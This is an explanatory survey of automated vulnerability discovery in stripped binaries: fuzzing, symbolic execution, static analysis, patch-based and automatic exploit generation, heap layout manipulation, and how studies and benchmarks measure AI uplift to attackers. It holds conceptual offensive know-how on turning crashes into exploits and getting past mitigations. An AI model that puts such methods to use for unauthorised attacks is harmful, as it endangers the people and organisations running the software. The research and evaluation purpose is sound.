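# Automated vulnerability discovery in compiled software and the measurement of AI cyber uplift

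## What do "binary vulnerability discovery" and "uplift" mean?

A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could use to break a program's security, and a binary is a program compiled into machine code, the form in which vendors ship most commercial software. Binary vulnerability discovery is the search for vulnerabilities in a program when the searcher has only the binary. Researchers and attackers have used tools to automate much of this work for decades, and AI agents (language models that run such tools and act on the results) now do it too. Uplift is the usual term for what AI adds to an attacker's abilities, compared with what the same attacker could do with the best non-AI tools.

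### From source code to binary

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C, with names and comments chosen for human readers. A compiler translates it into instructions for a processor, which doesn't need the names or comments. Yang, Luo and Li (2026), in *Behavioral Containment*, explain that compilation removes the names and types of variables and replaces the labelled fields of a data structure with numeric offsets in memory. Optimisation then reorders operations and removes some of them. The compiler may also copy the body of one function into another that calls it, so one function in the binary can contain code from several in the source. Different compilers, or different settings on the same compiler, produce different machine code from identical source.

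A binary may still carry a symbol table, which lists the names and addresses of its functions and global variables, and debugging information that ties instructions to lines of source. Vendors commonly strip both before release. *SK2Decompile* (2025) shows the effect on a piece of database code. Before stripping, an analyst can tell roughly what the code is for from names such as "deadlock_search" and "change_victim". Afterwards, the analyst sees placeholders such as "sub_100390", which record only an address. Even finding where one function ends and the next begins takes work in a stripped binary.

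Most analysts avoid reading raw machine code for long by using a decompiler, a program that turns machine code back into something resembling C. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) dates research on the idea to the 1960s and describes how traditional decompilers such as Ghidra and Hex-Rays work in stages. They convert the bytes into readable instructions and then into a simpler intermediate language, work out which blocks of code can follow which, trace how data moves, infer types, and write out loops and conditions. As *REFORGE* (2026) points out, the result recovers only part of the program's structure and cannot bring back the discarded names.

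Yang and colleagues give an example from LibXML2, a library for reading XML files. One of its functions frees the memory used by an "entity", a named piece of content. In the stripped binary, it is one of about 2,300 functions. The source code checks whether the entity belongs to a document, but in the decompiled version this becomes a check of whether the value 64 bytes past some address is zero. Some function calls are missing their arguments, and a check that the programmer wrote once appears twice.

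People outside the vendor who study closed software normally have only the binary. *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (Lee, Kim and Zhang, 2026) uses the example of Windows, which by Microsoft's count runs on more than 1.4 billion devices a month. Analysts outside Microsoft have to recover the layout of objects and the relationships between functions before they can reason about a flaw. Lee and colleagues observe that most evaluations of AI agents in security give the agent the source code. A good score on those evaluations is weaker evidence about what an attacker could do with only the binary.

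### From a flaw to an exploit

Memory-safety flaws are a large family of vulnerabilities in compiled programs. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *U.S. and International Partners Issue Recommendations to Secure Software Products* (2023), defines them as coding errors that let a program access, write, allocate or free memory in unintended ways. Examples include using memory after freeing it and writing past the end of a reserved block of memory (a buffer overflow).

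A hypothetical photo viewer copies each image's caption into a buffer with room for 64 characters. It reads the caption's length from the image file, but the programmer forgot to compare that length with 64. A reviewer with the source code might notice the missing comparison beside a variable called "caption". In the stripped binary, the same mistake appears as a copy of unknown length to an unnamed location, in one of thousands of unnamed functions.

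The flaw does no harm until the viewer opens a file that triggers it. An attacker who suspects the flaw has to build an image that passes the viewer's earlier checks and contains a caption too long for the buffer. The extra characters overwrite whatever lies beyond the buffer. If that space is unused, the viewer keeps running. If it holds something the viewer needs, the viewer may crash, meaning that it tries to use the corrupted value and fails, and the operating system shuts it down. An image that shows the flaw is real, usually by causing such a crash, is called a proof of concept (PoC), and it doesn't give anyone control of the program. A crash can still be an attack, and NSA's *Software Memory Safety* (2023) lists crashing a program at will among the things careless memory management lets an attacker do. This may be damage enough on a server that people depend on, but it is only a nuisance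 in a photo viewer.

To get further, the attacker must choose the damage rather than leave it to chance. Suppose the value just past the buffer sets how much of some other data the viewer displays. Overwriting it with a larger number makes the viewer reveal memory that it should have kept private. This gives the attacker a primitive, which is a limited ability gained from a flaw, in this case the ability to read some memory. Another flaw, or another use of this one, might let the attacker write to memory. Attackers combine primitives to build an exploit, an input or program that uses a flaw to do something forbidden, such as running the attacker's own code.

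Mitigations are defences that make flaws harder to exploit without removing them. Address randomisation loads a program's code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker cannot know in advance where anything is. A stack canary is a secret value stored beside the record of where a function should return to, and the program halts if an overflow has changed it. A sandbox confines a program, or part of one, so that an attacker who takes it over still cannot reach what lies outside. In the photo viewer, a canary could limit a promising overflow to causing a crash. Randomisation would force the attacker to learn some addresses first, and a sandbox might keep an attacker with full control of the viewer from reaching the user's other files.

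*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides this climb into 16 separately measured capabilities, grouped in five tiers. Its target is V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. From lowest to highest, the tiers are executing the faulty lines of code, triggering the bug, gaining primitives that work inside V8's own sandbox, gaining primitives that reach the memory of the whole process, and controlling what the program executes. Each capability has an oracle, an automatic check that decides whether the claimed result is real. To confirm a crash, the oracle runs the same input on the vulnerable and repaired versions, and only the vulnerable version may fail. To confirm a read primitive, the oracle hides a random number in memory and requires the attacker's code to return it.

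Lee and Brumley criticise earlier benchmarks for recording a single pass or fail for the whole process of exploiting a program, often counting a crash as a pass. Such a score cannot distinguish a system that can crash programs from one that can take them over, and human specialists regard these as different skills. The criticism applies less to *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which also gives a single verdict but requires unauthorised code execution for a pass.

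The claim that an AI system "found a vulnerability" can refer to detection, reproduction or exploitation. Detection means pointing to a flaw. The tool that Yang and colleagues built only detects flaws. Given a published fix, it classifies a binary as containing either the vulnerable or the repaired code, but it produces no input to demonstrate the flaw. Reproduction means making a PoC for an already identified flaw. Exploitation means using the flaw to gain unauthorized access. In their work on Windows, Lee and colleagues separate discovering a suspected flaw from validating it, and they count validation as complete only when a debugger records the crash.

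Vulnerabilities also differ in what the attacker knows at the start. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker. An N-day is a flaw already disclosed or patched but still present on some systems (Yang and colleagues use the narrower term "1-day"). The patch for an N-day helps the attacker by showing which lines were wrong. ExploitBench gives its agents the patch but no proof of concept, while ExploitGym gives them an input that triggers the flaw and withholds the patch by default. Both therefore measure what happens after discovery, so a high score on either is not evidence that a model can find zero-days. N-days remain a practical danger because products keep shipping old copies of shared code, which defenders can have trouble recognising. In the LibXML2 case, the main difference between the vulnerable function and the repaired one is that the patch removed five of the six ownership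 tests.

### What uplift compares

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) describes uplift studies as measuring how much access to AI changes a person's performance on a task relative to a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise. For an attacker, the counterfactual is the same actor with the same goal and the same amount of time, using the best non-AI tools. If a student with AI builds an exploit in a week and an expert without it needs a month, the comparison doesn't measure uplift, because they differ in skill as well as tools.

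In practice, people use "uplift" more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that leading organisations use the term in conflicting ways. The UK's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, while OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model over its predecessor. The paper prefers the neutral "treatment effect" because "uplift" presupposes a gain. The objection is fair, since AI can leave performance unchanged or make it worse, and a measured uplift of zero or less is a legitimate result.

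A harder dispute is over what the comparison group should be allowed to use. Some studies allow only ordinary web search, while others add human experts or specialised software. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed remarked that "it's always relative to something". It is also unclear whether last year's AI should count as an existing tool. Attackers have it, which is a reason to include it. But if the baseline moves up with every release, each new model seems to add only a little uplift while the total keeps growing, a danger that another interviewee likened to the boiling frog. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses attackers who make little or no use of AI as its baseline, which keeps the total uplift visible, but such attackers become less typical every year.

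Uplift, the improvement a model gives its users, can differ from what the model can do alone. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that a high score on a benchmark, which tests only the model, does not imply that the model's users will do better at real tasks. They may ask poorly or fail to recognise a right answer. A model may also need hardly any help from a person, as two studies from the research institute RAND showed. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), nearly all participants failed the harder challenges, with or without AI. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then reported that AI agents solved the same challenges with little guidance. The agents also ran on newer models, so the different results may reflect the newer models, the use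 of agents, or both. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, reports that its members' safety policies typically set separate thresholds for help to non-experts and for fully autonomous attacks.

Harm is a further step away. It depends on how many people attack, how often they try, whom they choose and how well the victims have defended themselves. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) isolates one part of this as "volume uplift":

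volume uplift = (attempts × actors, with AI) ÷ (attempts × actors, at baseline)

Here "attempts" means attempts per actor per year. If AI doubled the number of attackers and each made one and a half times as many attempts, the ratio would be 3, even though individual attacks were no better. The ratio can also fall below 1, as it did in one of the model's espionage scenarios. It doesn't measure the damage from a successful attack, which must be estimated separately.

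### Why a free fuzzer belongs in the baseline

Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. Fuzzers such as AFL++ and libFuzzer are free to download, so attackers can already use them without AI. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) focuses on marginal risk, the risk that a technology adds to what existing technology already permits. It applies this idea in detail to two misuse risks, including automated vulnerability detection, where it counts fuzzing tools as part of the risk that exists without openly released models. Amazon's safety threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum records it, likewise counts only uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools". If a trial gives its control group only a search engine, the uplift it measures includes crashes that a fuzzer would have found without AI. The same caution applies to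 benchmarks such as ExploitGym. Its 520 flaws in ordinary programs come mainly from OSS-Fuzz, Google's continuous fuzzing service, so a fuzzer had found most of them before any model tried to exploit them.

Uplift comparisons hold the attacker constant because a free tool is no use to someone who cannot set it up. An expert with a fuzzer may already have more crashes than they have time to examine, while a beginner may have none. An AI agent that only ran the fuzzer for the beginner would provide real uplift without finding anything the fuzzer could not.

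A fuzzer typically produces a crashing input, which is only an early step toward an exploit. Whether AI makes an attacker more dangerous by supplying more or better crashes depends on what the attacker lacked. An attacker who had too few flaws to work on gains a great deal, while one who already had plenty but could not turn them into primitives or get past the mitigations gains little from more. The central question is therefore whether getting better at finding flaws makes an attacker better at producing working exploits.

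## How do the established methods find flaws in compiled programs?

Before language models, the three main methods for automating the search for flaws were fuzzing, symbolic execution and static analysis. Symbolic execution treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that send the program down a chosen path. Static analysis examines the code without running it. All three can work on a binary, though less well than with the source code.

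### Fuzzing with random characters

In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) trace their project to a storm that caused noise on a dial-up line one of them was using. The noise added stray characters to his typing, which crashed standard programs. They wrote a program called fuzz to generate streams of up to 100,000 random characters, and fed its output to 88 utilities on several versions of UNIX. On the six versions they tested widely, between 24.5% and 33.3% of the utilities crashed or hung (ran on without finishing). IBM's AIX, a commercial product that had already been tested, had the lowest failure rate, with 12 of its 49 utilities failing.

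The experiment did not require knowing what any program was for. A script looked for the file that UNIX saves when a program crashes, and if a program ended normally, Miller and his co-authors counted the run as a success without checking its output. This check takes little effort and works on almost any program, but it misses every error that leaves the program running. Miller, Koski and colleagues repeated the tests in 1995 for *Fuzz Revisited* and found that every system they could compare had become more reliable, though failure rates were still significant.

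### How coverage steers a fuzzer

Purely random input rarely gets far into a program that expects a particular format. The photo viewer described earlier would reject nearly all of it within the first few bytes, before reaching the code that copies captions. Modern fuzzers get deeper by tracking coverage, meaning which parts of the program each input causes to run.

The best-known design is American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), the ancestor of AFL++. It starts from a sample file and makes small changes, such as flipping bits, adding small numbers or splicing two files together. It runs the program on each altered file and keeps the file as a starting point for further changes only if the run reaches code that no earlier run had reached. AFL makes each change without predicting its effect, but over many rounds this selection makes the kept files increasingly resemble the input the program is designed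 to handle.

AFL measures coverage in edges, which are jumps from one block of instructions to another. AFL++'s *Technical “whitepaper” for afl-fuzz* explains that edges are more informative than blocks because they distinguish runs that visit the same blocks in a different order, such as A, B, C, D, E and A, B, D, C, E. This matters because security flaws more often come from an unexpected jump than from merely reaching a new block. AFL also counts roughly how often each jump occurs, and it treats a change from one repetition to two as new behaviour but ignores a change from 47 to 48.

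The same document reports a test on GNU patch, a program that applies lists of edits to files. Starting from a dummy text file, unguided fuzzing reached 265 edges, and AFL reached 2,597 in a comparable number of runs. The best file from unguided fuzzing contained the first four bytes of a valid edit list, whereas AFL built a list with four complete sections without being given the format. A second experiment started from a valid edit list and allowed only simple, orderly changes. The gap narrowed, with AFL reaching 2,040 edges and unguided fuzzing 1,409, and AFL found one crash while unguided fuzzing found none. Feedback seems to matter most when there are no good sample files, though results from a single program are weak evidence.

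### What it costs to fuzz a binary

When source code is available, the compiler can insert a few instructions at each branch to record coverage. Someone with only the binary must add the recording afterwards. A program such as QEMU can do this while the binary runs, translating its instructions block by block and inserting the recording. Rewriting the binary before running it is faster but easy to get wrong, because inserted instructions shift the addresses of everything after them. Some Intel processors can also log branches in hardware, but decoding the log takes time.

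Speed matters because a slower fuzzer tries fewer inputs in the same time. *Breaking Through Binaries*, by Nagy, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, reports an overhead of 18% to 32% for compiler-inserted recording, more than 600% for QEMU, and more than 10,000% for a translator called PIN. With QEMU, each run therefore takes more than seven times as long. Their own rewriting tool, ZAFL, had an overhead of 27%, and in their tests it found 37% to 131% more distinct crashes than AFL with QEMU.

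AFL++'s *Fuzzing binary-only targets* reports a smaller slowdown for QEMU, to about half speed. It likewise reports that PIN is nearly unusable and that ZAFL comes close to compiler speed. AFL++'s developers have improved their version of QEMU, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, a patient attacker can fuzz closed software with free tools, and the lack of source code mainly slows the work rather than preventing it.

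### Sanitizers, and flaws that do not crash

A fuzzer that detects only crashes misses an overflow into unused memory. A sanitizer is a set of extra checks that make the program fail visibly as soon as such an error occurs.

*AddressSanitizer* (Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, 2012) describes the most widely known sanitizer. It places forbidden strips of memory, called red zones, around each block of data. It also keeps a smaller map of memory in which one byte describes eight bytes of the program's memory. A zero means the program may use all eight, a number from 1 to 7 means it may use only that many, and a negative number means it may use none. Before each read or write, the program checks the map and stops if the access is forbidden. In the photo viewer, the 65th character of a caption would land in a red zone, and the sanitizer would stop the program and report the offending instruction.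 When the program frees a block of memory, AddressSanitizer marks the whole block as forbidden and delays its reuse so that it can detect later accesses.

These checks slowed programs by 73% on average and used 3.4 times the memory. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation now gives a typical slowdown of 2x. The checks can miss a write that skips past the red zone into another valid block, or a use of freed memory after that memory has left quarantine.

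AddressSanitizer in its standard form needs source code because the compiler inserts its checks. Serebryany and colleagues noted that the tools then available for binaries could catch errors in the heap, where programs request memory as they run, but missed nearly all overruns of local and global variables. A stripped binary doesn't mark where one variable ends and the next begins. Fuzzing a binary therefore detects fewer of the memory errors it triggers than fuzzing with source code does, and it is also slower.

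Sanitizers also broaden what counts as a finding. AddressSanitizer reports a one-byte overrun into padding just as it reports one that overwrites a critical value, though only the second may be useful to an attacker. Adding a sanitizer to a fuzzer can therefore produce many more reports without a matching increase in exploitable flaws found.

Logic flaws are harder to catch. Suppose the viewer protects a private album with a password but also accepts an empty one. Given an empty password, it opens the album and exits normally. The crash check and the sanitizer detect nothing because there is no crash or memory error, so the fuzzer records the run as a success. To catch the flaw, someone must first write a check for the rule that an empty password should fail.

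For some programs, it is easy to build an oracle, a check on whether the program behaved correctly. Google (2017) gives the example of a carry error in the arithmetic of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. A tester can check arithmetic by comparing the result with a second program's. Access rules are harder to check because they differ from one program to the next, and a tester with only the binary often has to guess what the designer intended.

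### OSS-Fuzz and the flaws that survive it

Since 2016, Google has run fuzzers on open-source projects for free through OSS-Fuzz, repeating the tests as developers change the code. According to Google's project page, *OSS-Fuzz*, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) puts OSS-Fuzz's false positive rate near zero, which is plausible because each report comes from a run that failed. In July 2026, Google connected the service to CodeMender, an AI agent that drafts repairs for memory-safety flaws in C and C++ projects.

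Years of continuous fuzzing still leave serious flaws behind. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that a researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in the media library GStreamer in December 2024, after OSS-Fuzz had covered it for seven years. GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, compared with OpenSSL's 139, and they reached about 19% of its code. Each fuzzer needs a harness, a small program that passes generated data to a chosen part of the library, and nobody had written enough of them for GStreamer.

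Other gaps have less to do with effort. OSS-Fuzz tested Poppler, a library for PDF files, to about 60% coverage, but Ubuntu's document viewer also loaded a library for an older format. OSS-Fuzz did not test that library at all, and it contained a critical flaw. One flaw in LibXML2 appears only with an input larger than two gigabytes, far above most fuzzers' size limit. Another, in Poppler, took 12 hours to trigger, while fuzzers typically give each run a few thousandths of a second.

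Full coverage doesn't guarantee that a fuzzer will find every flaw either. GitHub describes a function that divides by a quantity computed from the input. The fuzzer ran it 1,910 times without a crash, because only one exact value makes the divisor zero and coverage feedback did not guide the fuzzer toward it. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) also questions whether short, frequent sessions keep finding flaws as well as long ones, which may have time to reach deeper code.

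### Solving for an input

Symbolic execution takes the guesswork out of exact values. Stephens, Grosen and colleagues (2016), in *Driller*, use a toy program that reads a number and reaches a hidden branch only if the number is greater than 10 and its square is 152,399,025. A fuzzer tries 1, 593, 183 and so on, and learns nothing from each failure. A symbolic execution tool calls the number x and follows the code, noting what x must satisfy at each branch. The list of conditions for reaching a given point is the path constraint, here

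x > 10 and x² = 152,399,025

The tool passes this to a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, and gets back 12,345.

Real programs contain many such checks. Many file formats, for example, begin with a "magic number", often four bytes long, that identifies the type of file. Four bytes have 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values. If a fuzzer guessed at random 1,000 times a second, it would need about 50 days on average to find the right one. Ordinary coverage feedback wouldn't help, because the program rejects three correct bytes in the same way as none. A solver can work out the required value directly from the comparison in the program's code.

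Fuzzer developers have since closed part of this gap. As Nagy and colleagues explain, some fuzzers split a four-byte comparison into four one-byte comparisons. Each correct byte then reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps the input that contains it. The expected number of tries falls from 4.3 billion to about 1,024 (four times 256), which takes roughly one second at the same speed. Solvers still have the advantage when a condition involves arithmetic on several parts of the input, but they can't get past a cryptographic hash, which is designed to make working backwards from the result infeasible.

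In *KLEE*, Cadar, Dunbar and Engler showed how well symbolic execution could work on ordinary software. They ran their tool, also called KLEE, on all 89 programs in the GNU Coreutils, a set of basic utilities much like those Miller had fuzzed. The tests it generated covered more than 90% of each program's lines on average, which was more than the developers' hand-written tests covered. KLEE works on intermediate code that a compiler produces from source, but later tools, including angr, applied the method to binaries.

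Many tools combine symbolic execution with an actual run of the program, which is called concolic execution (from "concrete" and "symbolic"). The tool runs the program on a real input, records the conditions along the path it took, reverses one of them and uses the solver to find an input that takes the other branch. Microsoft's SAGE applied this method to binaries. University of Washington course notes describe both SAGE and KLEE as "whitebox" tools, which generate tests from knowledge of a program's implementation.

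The typical failure of the whole family is path explosion. Each branch that depends on the input can go two ways, so a program with 30 independent branches in a row has 2³⁰ paths, or about 1.07 billion. A tool that handled 1,000 paths a second would need more than 12 days to cover them. Ten more branches would multiply the number of paths by 1,024 and increase the time to about 35 years. Loops make the problem worse. If the photo viewer makes one yes-or-no decision for each character of a caption, a 64-character caption alone gives 2⁶⁴ paths.

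A coverage-guided fuzzer avoids the explosion by ignoring most paths. Those 30 branches have only 60 outcomes in total, and two inputs could cover them all if one took the yes side of every branch and the other took the no side. AFL discards any later input that only combines known outcomes in a new order. This keeps the search manageable, but it may cause AFL to miss a flaw that needs one particular combination of outcomes.

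### Why Driller combined fuzzing with solving

Stephens and colleagues, who designed Driller, noticed that fuzzing and concolic execution fail in different places. They distinguish general input, such as a user's name, for which many values are valid, from specific input, such as a command word, for which only a few are. Checks on specific input divide a program into compartments. A fuzzer explores the code within a compartment quickly but cannot guess the input needed to reach the next one. A concolic tool can work out that input, but it faces too many paths if it also has to explore the code within each compartment.

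Driller therefore starts with fuzzing, which takes less computation. When the fuzzer stops reaching new code, Driller passes the inputs found so far to its concolic engine. The engine follows the program's path on each input and looks for branches that the fuzzer has only taken one way. It solves for inputs that take the other way and returns them to the fuzzer, which continues from there. In one example, a program reads a configuration file that must begin with a magic number. The fuzzer can't get past that check until the engine supplies the number. The fuzzer then explores the start-up code until it gets stuck on the names of the settings. The engine supplies those too, including one that leads directly to a crash.

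Stephens and colleagues tested Driller on 126 binaries from the qualifying round of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest for automated security systems run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Driller found as many vulnerabilities as the round's top-scoring team in the same time. The concolic engine produced useful new inputs for only 13 of the 41 programs on which the fuzzer got stuck. The contest programs were also much smaller than a browser or an operating system, where path explosion is a more serious obstacle.

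Driller counted a flaw as found once it had an input that crashed the program. Making the crash useful to an attacker was a separate problem, which other contest software also had to solve.

### Reading a stripped binary without running it

Static analysis can examine code that no test has reached, including code that runs only on rare hardware or after an unlikely error. On a stripped binary, it first has to reconstruct information the compiler discarded.

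The analyser finds functions by following calls from known starting points and by recognising the instructions that compilers usually put at the start of a function. It can make mistakes when data is stored among the instructions or when no visible call leads to a function. It infers a value's type from how the program uses the value. If the program reads from the address a value holds, the value is probably a pointer. If the program passes the value to a known library function, that function's documented inputs help identify the type.

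Indirect calls are harder to follow than direct ones because the instruction doesn't name its destination, and the program instead looks it up in memory while it runs. Windows components written in C++ do this constantly, as Lee and colleagues describe, because each object carries a pointer to a table of its functions and the code calls whichever function is at a given position in the table. If an analyser can't determine which table applies, it can't determine where the program goes next. It can treat every plausible function as a possible destination, which adds many impossible routes, or follow only the destinations it can confirm and miss real ones.

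After this reconstruction, a typical analyser traces data from a source, where an attacker can supply a value, to a sink, where a bad value does damage. *Veritas* (Zheng, Jana and colleagues, 2026) uses a flaw in an image reader to show how an analyser can lose track of the data. One function sets up a data structure. A second builds a table in it, sized by the largest colour value that the file declares. A third looks up entries in the table using bytes from the file, and a byte larger than the declared maximum causes a read past the end of the table. These functions don't call one another and are connected only through the shared structure, so an analyser that follows only calls misses the flaw.

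Even a complete path from source to sink shows only that a flaw is plausible. Zheng and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis until a run of the program shows that all the necessary conditions can hold at once. In the image reader, the file must both contain the oversized byte and select the right decoding routine.

Static analysis cannot be exact for every program. If an analyser could always tell whether a program will overflow a buffer, it could also tell whether a program that never overflows will finish. Adding a deliberate overflow as the program's last step would make it overflow only if it finishes, so predicting the overflow would settle the question. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide whether a program finishes for all programs. Exact analysis is possible in principle on a real computer because its memory is finite, but there are far too many possible memory states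 to check one by one.

Analysers therefore approximate, and the approximation causes errors. Suppose the photo viewer sets a length to 32 for thumbnails and 200 for full-size pictures, but copies that many characters into its 64-character buffer only for thumbnails. An analyser that merges the two cases records a length "between 32 and 200" and warns of an overflow that cannot happen. It could track the cases separately, but that leads to path explosion again, because the number of cases doubles with every such choice.

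The designer of an analysis tool can choose whether to accept missed flaws or false alarms. A sound analysis considers everything the program might do, so it misses no flaw of the kind it looks for, but it raises false alarms. If it raises no alarm, the program has no such flaws, provided that the analysis reconstructed the binary correctly. Most practical bug-finding tools give up that guarantee to keep the number of warnings manageable, yet they can still both miss flaws and raise false alarms. When Lee and colleagues compared their AI agent with a leading static analyser on Windows components, the analyser found at most 35 of 64 vulnerable functions and raised many false alarms.

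Analysts can avoid some of these difficulties when they already know the flaw. *VulBinLLM* (Hussain, Huang et al., 2025) notes that static tools commonly use pattern matching to detect known vulnerabilities. Binary similarity search is a more flexible form of pattern matching. It summarises each function by features that tend to survive compilation, such as the shape of its branches, the constants it uses and the library functions it calls, then looks for functions with summaries similar to that of a known vulnerable function. This works well for finding N-days in shared libraries. However, different compiler settings can make copies of the same function look different, and a repaired function may closely resemble the vulnerable version, as in the LibXML2 case.

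### What each method gives the person using it

Fuzzing and symbolic execution produce an input that anyone can run again, while static analysis only identifies a place to look, and someone still has to work out how to reach it. Neither result establishes whether the flaw is exploitable. AFL's design document describes the exploitability of many crashes as ambiguous. AFL therefore has a mode that varies a crashing input while preserving the crash, so that a person can see what else the flaw might do and judge whether it is exploitable.

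| Method | Needs | Finds | Misses | Proves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | A program that runs, a way to feed it data and, ideally, sample files | Crashes and memory errors within reach of small changes to an input | Code behind exact checks, flaws that need huge inputs or long runs, and logic flaws for which nobody wrote a check | That a particular input makes the program fail; finding nothing proves nothing |
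| Symbolic and concolic execution | A solver and an accurate model of the instructions and the operating system | Inputs that satisfy exact conditions | Flaws beyond the point where paths multiply, or behind conditions the solver cannot handle | That an input follows a given path or, if the conditions contradict each other, that none does |
| Static analysis | The binary and a good reconstruction of its functions, types and calls | Suspicious code anywhere, including code that tests never reach | Flaws outside its rules or beyond calls it cannot resolve | If sound, the absence of one kind of flaw; an alarm alone proves nothing |
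| Binary similarity search | A known vulnerable function to compare against | Copies of known flaws in other products | New flaws and heavily altered copies | Only a resemblance, which an analyst must confirm |

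## How were exploits built before language models?

Before language models, specialists usually turned crashes into exploits by hand. Several research groups tried to automate parts of this work, but their tools succeeded mainly on simple flaws in programs with few defences.

### Exploits derived from patches

Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues built a tool that automatically derives exploits from patches (*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, 2008). They reasoned that programmers often fix a flaw by adding a check for bad input, so an input that fails the new check will probably exploit the old version.

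Suppose the maker of the photo viewer releases an update that rejects captions longer than 64 characters. The tool compares the old and new binaries, finds the added comparison and builds a formula describing the inputs that reach it and fail it:

(conditions for reaching the check) ∧ (length > 64)

The symbol ∧ means "and". A constraint solver looks for a file that satisfies both parts, and the tool runs the old version on that file to confirm that it misbehaves.

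Brumley and his co-authors generated exploits for five Microsoft programs this way, usually within minutes. Windows Update needed about 24 hours to reach 80% of the computers it served, so they argued that the first people to receive a patch could attack most of the others before they had a chance to install it. The method works only when the fix adds a new check, so it would have failed if the viewer's maker had enlarged the buffer instead.

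They also defined an exploit loosely, as any input that breaks a chosen safety rule. Three of the five inputs at first only crashed a program, and a fourth froze the whole computer. The researchers did take control in the three crashing cases, but they had to relaunch the attack until memory had the layout the exploit needed. Errata Security's *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008) objected that a working exploit takes many steps and that the tool automated one of them. This objection is fair for the crashes but less fair for the fifth flaw, in a web server, where an input that failed the new check was enough to read protected files.

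### Solving for control of the program

Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, asked the solver for more than a failure. Their tool, named after the phrase "automatic exploit generation", looks for an input x that satisfies two conditions at once:

bug(x) ∧ exploit(x) = true

The first condition is that x causes a memory error. The second is that the error makes the program jump to code the attacker chose, which is called a control-flow hijack. In the photo viewer, a 65-character caption would meet the first condition. To meet the second, the extra characters would also have to overwrite the current function's return address with one useful to the attacker.

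The second condition depends on details that the source code doesn't show. Avgerinos and colleagues give the example of a program that copies 12 bytes into a buffer declared as 10 bytes long. This is a mistake, but a modern compiler would usually round the buffer up to 16 bytes, so the copy would damage nothing. AEG therefore searched for flaws in the source code, then ran the compiled program to measure its memory layout.

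AEG produced 16 exploits for 14 open-source programs, in just under two minutes on average. Two of the exploits used previously unreported flaws. The team picked the programs from public lists of known vulnerabilities, so the results don't give a success rate. For six of the exploits, a person had to supply part of the input. AEG also needed source code, and it handled only overflows on the stack (the area of memory that holds a function's local variables and return address) and format-string flaws, in which a program treats a user's text as formatting instructions. It did not try to defeat address randomisation or non-executable memory, which stops a program from running data as code.

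Avgerinos and colleagues nevertheless concluded that untrained attackers could create zero-day exploits more easily than people had believed. Their two zero-days are weak evidence for this, because both exploited how a program reads settings from the user who starts it, and the team admitted that most attacks of this kind are not very exciting.

A year later the same group extended the method to stripped binaries. Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues (2012), in *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code*, reported exploits for 29 programs, 22 on Linux and seven on Windows, including two zero-days. Each exploit took between about two seconds and nearly four hours. For ten of the 29, the team gave Mayhem an input that already crashed the program. In a further test on six programs, the team supplied less and less of the starting input, and in most cases removing one more character eventually stopped Mayhem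 from finding the flaw within the time limit.

Mayhem ignored the same two mitigations as AEG, and Cha and colleagues expected those mitigations to stop most of its exploits. They noted that their earlier tool, Q, could rework a broken exploit to get past both mitigations, but they didn't connect it to Mayhem. Q needed the program to leave some of its code at a fixed address, which was common at the time.

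### From 756 crashes to four exploits

The Carnegie Mellon group behind these tools later measured how many crashes lead to exploits. *Automatic Exploit Generation*, an overview of the group's work written in early 2013, describes running a very simple fuzzing script on 1,168 programs from Debian Linux. In 13 minutes, the script produced 756 crashes from 52 distinct bugs. Five of those bugs allowed a control-flow hijack, and Mayhem built exploits for four of them, each in 28 seconds or less. It failed on the fifth because a single unnecessary condition overwhelmed the solver.

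Even five is a generous count, because the team set aside the question of whether mitigations would have blocked the exploits, and they chose one of the programs as their main example because attackers would have little use for it. A larger project on the same collection had found more than 13,000 bugs, of which more than 150, or a little over 1%, were exploitable. The real share may be higher, since a tool like Mayhem can prove that some bugs are exploitable but can't prove that the rest aren't.

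The overview describes exploit generation in practice as mostly manual and automatic generation as "far from being solved". Automatic tools could not handle programs the size of Internet Explorer or most heap vulnerabilities.

### Arranging the heap

Heap flaws are harder to exploit automatically because the attacker has to arrange the memory first. The compiler largely decides what lies next to a buffer on the stack, but on the heap this depends on every block of memory the program has requested and released. An attacker can't directly choose where a block goes, but can use the program's ordinary functions to open and fill gaps. In the photo viewer, this might mean opening and closing pictures of different sizes until the caption's buffer lands just before something worth overwriting. Each action may also make the program request other blocks that get in the way, which specialists call noise.

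In *Automatic Heap Layout Manipulation for Exploitation*, Heelan, Melham and Kroening (2018) found that a largely random search could often solve this puzzle. Their tool, SHRIKE, combined fragments of PHP code and ran the results until two chosen blocks ended up side by side. With a limit of 12 hours per problem, it solved 21 of 30 test problems, including all 15 without noise but only six of the 15 with it. They also used SHRIKE to build one complete exploit, with a person writing the outline and the tool filling in the heap layout.

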